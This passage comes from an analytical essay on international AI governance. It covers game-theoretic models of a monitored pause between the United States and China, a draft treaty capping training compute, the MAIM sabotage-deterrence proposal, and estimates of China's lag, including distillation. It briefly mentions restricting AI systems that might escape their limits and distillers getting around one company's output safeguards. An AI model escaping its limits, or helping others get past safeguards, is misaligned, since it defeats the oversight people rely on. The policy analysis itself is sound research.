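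Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it alone advances, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it alone holds back. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader discovers cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries race. Compared with both holding back, a cheat therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. Cheating leaves a country worse off on average when the chance of being caught in time is above 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

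Inspectors need at least that 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat before the follower catches up. If they discover cheating at an average rate of m cases a month, their chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is about 0.38. So m must be at least 0.032 if they have 12 months and at least 0.067 if they have 5.7 months, which is about twice the detection rate.

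Better monitoring costs more, and each country's payoff is only 1.5 higher if both show restraint under the agreement than if they race. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than this gain once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The table shows how other assumptions change that date.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
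|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, relies on its own research, and is still six months behind | Never |

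Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating. The last row is discouraging because it suggests an agreement gets harder to sustain as China catches up.

Gan presents these dates as illustrations. They depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, and the model uses a fairly small reward for cheating. If a successful cheat gained three times what a failed one lost, as in the 75 per cent example, the monitoring needed on the first day would cost more than twice what either country was willing to pay. Even in the main example, monitoring at the 32 per cent threshold would let 68 per cent of attempts succeed. It would deter a government that weighs its chances as Gan assumes, but would give little protection against one that cheats anyway. The cost of monitoring also leaves out the military and commercial secrets that inspectors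 might learn.

The model's assumption that being overtaken is a disaster for the leader is open to question. In the same calculations, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

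The leader must also be willing to restart. If a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, as it does in the scenario behind Gan's numbers, the leader would rather tolerate the cheating than race. The threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The warning time shrinks only because both countries keep adding compute. A pause on training that lets each side keep buying chips is therefore weaker than a limit on chips. In Gan's version with two equal countries, where a 12-month lead would be decisive, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. By the same formula, halving the growth rate of compute would extend the agreement to about month 22. Stopping that growth would keep the warning time constant, although better algorithms could still shorten it.

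### A draft treaty to stop before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that tries to control both chips and research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main thresholds count the calculations used to train a system:

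- Nobody may train a system using more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ on further training of an existing one.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations are allowed, but only under monitoring.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared, monitored facility.

These limits are very low by current standards. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the proposed maximum. The treaty would let people keep using existing systems, so it would be less disruptive than switching off every chip.

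The limit on clusters is meant to keep undeclared clusters too small to matter. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A cheater would need many such clusters and would have to connect them or find a way to train across separate sites.

Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the treaty than small hidden clusters. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after a little over four years a training run at the legal limit would be as effective as GPT-4's. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. That ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to discover it.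 Limiting compute would make such ideas slower to test, but a country that broke the treaty later could use everything its researchers had learned.

The authors acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. The Trump administration's position makes that clear, and Gao prefers to restrict only systems that might escape their limits, which is much narrower than a ban at a twentieth of GPT-4's scale.

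### Threatening sabotage instead of relying on trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a different kind of deterrence. They argue that a state will sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner lasting dominance, so each state should expect its own bid for dominance to fail. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

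The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, the attacker could target the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this deterrent already exists to some extent, because data centres are large and fragile. To make it more stable, they want states to tell each other which attacks would follow which provocations, and to build data centres far from cities.

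Deterrence by sabotage doesn't require either side to trust the other's promises. It works because a country that expects its project to fail has less reason to race alone. But the attacker still has to detect the project in time, be willing to attack, and succeed. If each of these is 90 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance of stopping the project is 73 per cent, just short of the 75 per cent needed for deterrence when G is 3 and L is 1.

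Willingness may be the weakest part. Bombing data centres in a nuclear power could start the war that Katzke and Futerman see as the first danger of a race. A government might hesitate to take that risk if its own experts disagreed about whether the rival's project was dangerous, and a rival that expected it to hesitate would not be deterred. Covert sabotage is less likely to cause a war, but the damage may last only weeks.

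The threat could also make the race harder to control. A country that expects an attack has reason to bury its data centres, spread them out and keep quiet about its progress, which would make inspections harder. It might also hurry to finish before the attack came. Once a system exists, copies of its weights can be stored elsewhere, so destroying the data centre that trained it may achieve little.

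Supporters can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so agreeing on some rules is safer than leaving each side to guess. That is a good argument for discussing red lines, but the rules would work only if each country could tell an ordinary AI project from a bid for dominance, which again requires some inspection.

### Would the United States lose its lead by slowing alone?

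The usual objection to a slowdown without a treaty is that China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead. A ChinaTalk article from late 2026 disputed this, arguing that much of China's speed comes from following American developers. It estimated that China was 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

The first figure relies mainly on the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The second starts from the 16-fold American advantage in compute. Based on how AI has improved with compute in the past, the Institute for Progress estimated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training their own systems on the outputs of American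 ones. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", as when a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another, because Chinese developers also benefit from published research, stolen secrets, and training data that gets cheaper a few months after American companies first buy it.

If these estimates are right, American companies would lose less of their lead by slowing down than one might expect. If they held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. The same is true of cutting compute. If a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter. American companies could give up half of their compute and still lead by almost ten months before distillation, or by about five months after it if Chinese developers again recovered half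 of the lead.

These figures have several weaknesses. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often hold back their best ones for months. The ChinaTalk article would add about two months to the American lead to account for this. The estimate for distillation rests on little evidence, including experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. The conversion from compute to months comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, a lead of a few months could matter far more.

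A lead of 13 to 14 months measures how far behind China would be if it had never been able to follow American work. If the United States stopped completely, China might catch up sooner, because its developers would keep what they have already learned. It might take as little as six or seven months if copied methods also sped up China's later work, or about 13 if its own compute set the pace. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year falls within this range. Gan also gives 12 months, but this isn't independent support because Gan took the figure from the AI Futures Project.

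Distilling American models may already be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but slowing American development would then do less to slow China. New chip controls could have a similar effect. According to Mint, Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their compute by renting it abroad, on top of the fifth that comes from smuggled chips. Losing both would set them back almost three months by the same conversion.

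The United States could therefore probably slow down somewhat without losing its lead. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Six weeks is about a quarter of the estimated US lead over China, but it could be most or all of Anthropic's lead over its American rivals.

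But keeping the lead would not remove the danger from China's own AI. Gan estimates an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if both countries pause for 12 months. However, the leader can't pause alone for longer than that without being overtaken, whereas an agreement would allow a joint pause of 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7 per cent.

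That last figure assumes that the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. If it can't, the follower still has to complete its own dangerous transition after the pause, with weaker safety research, and the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.
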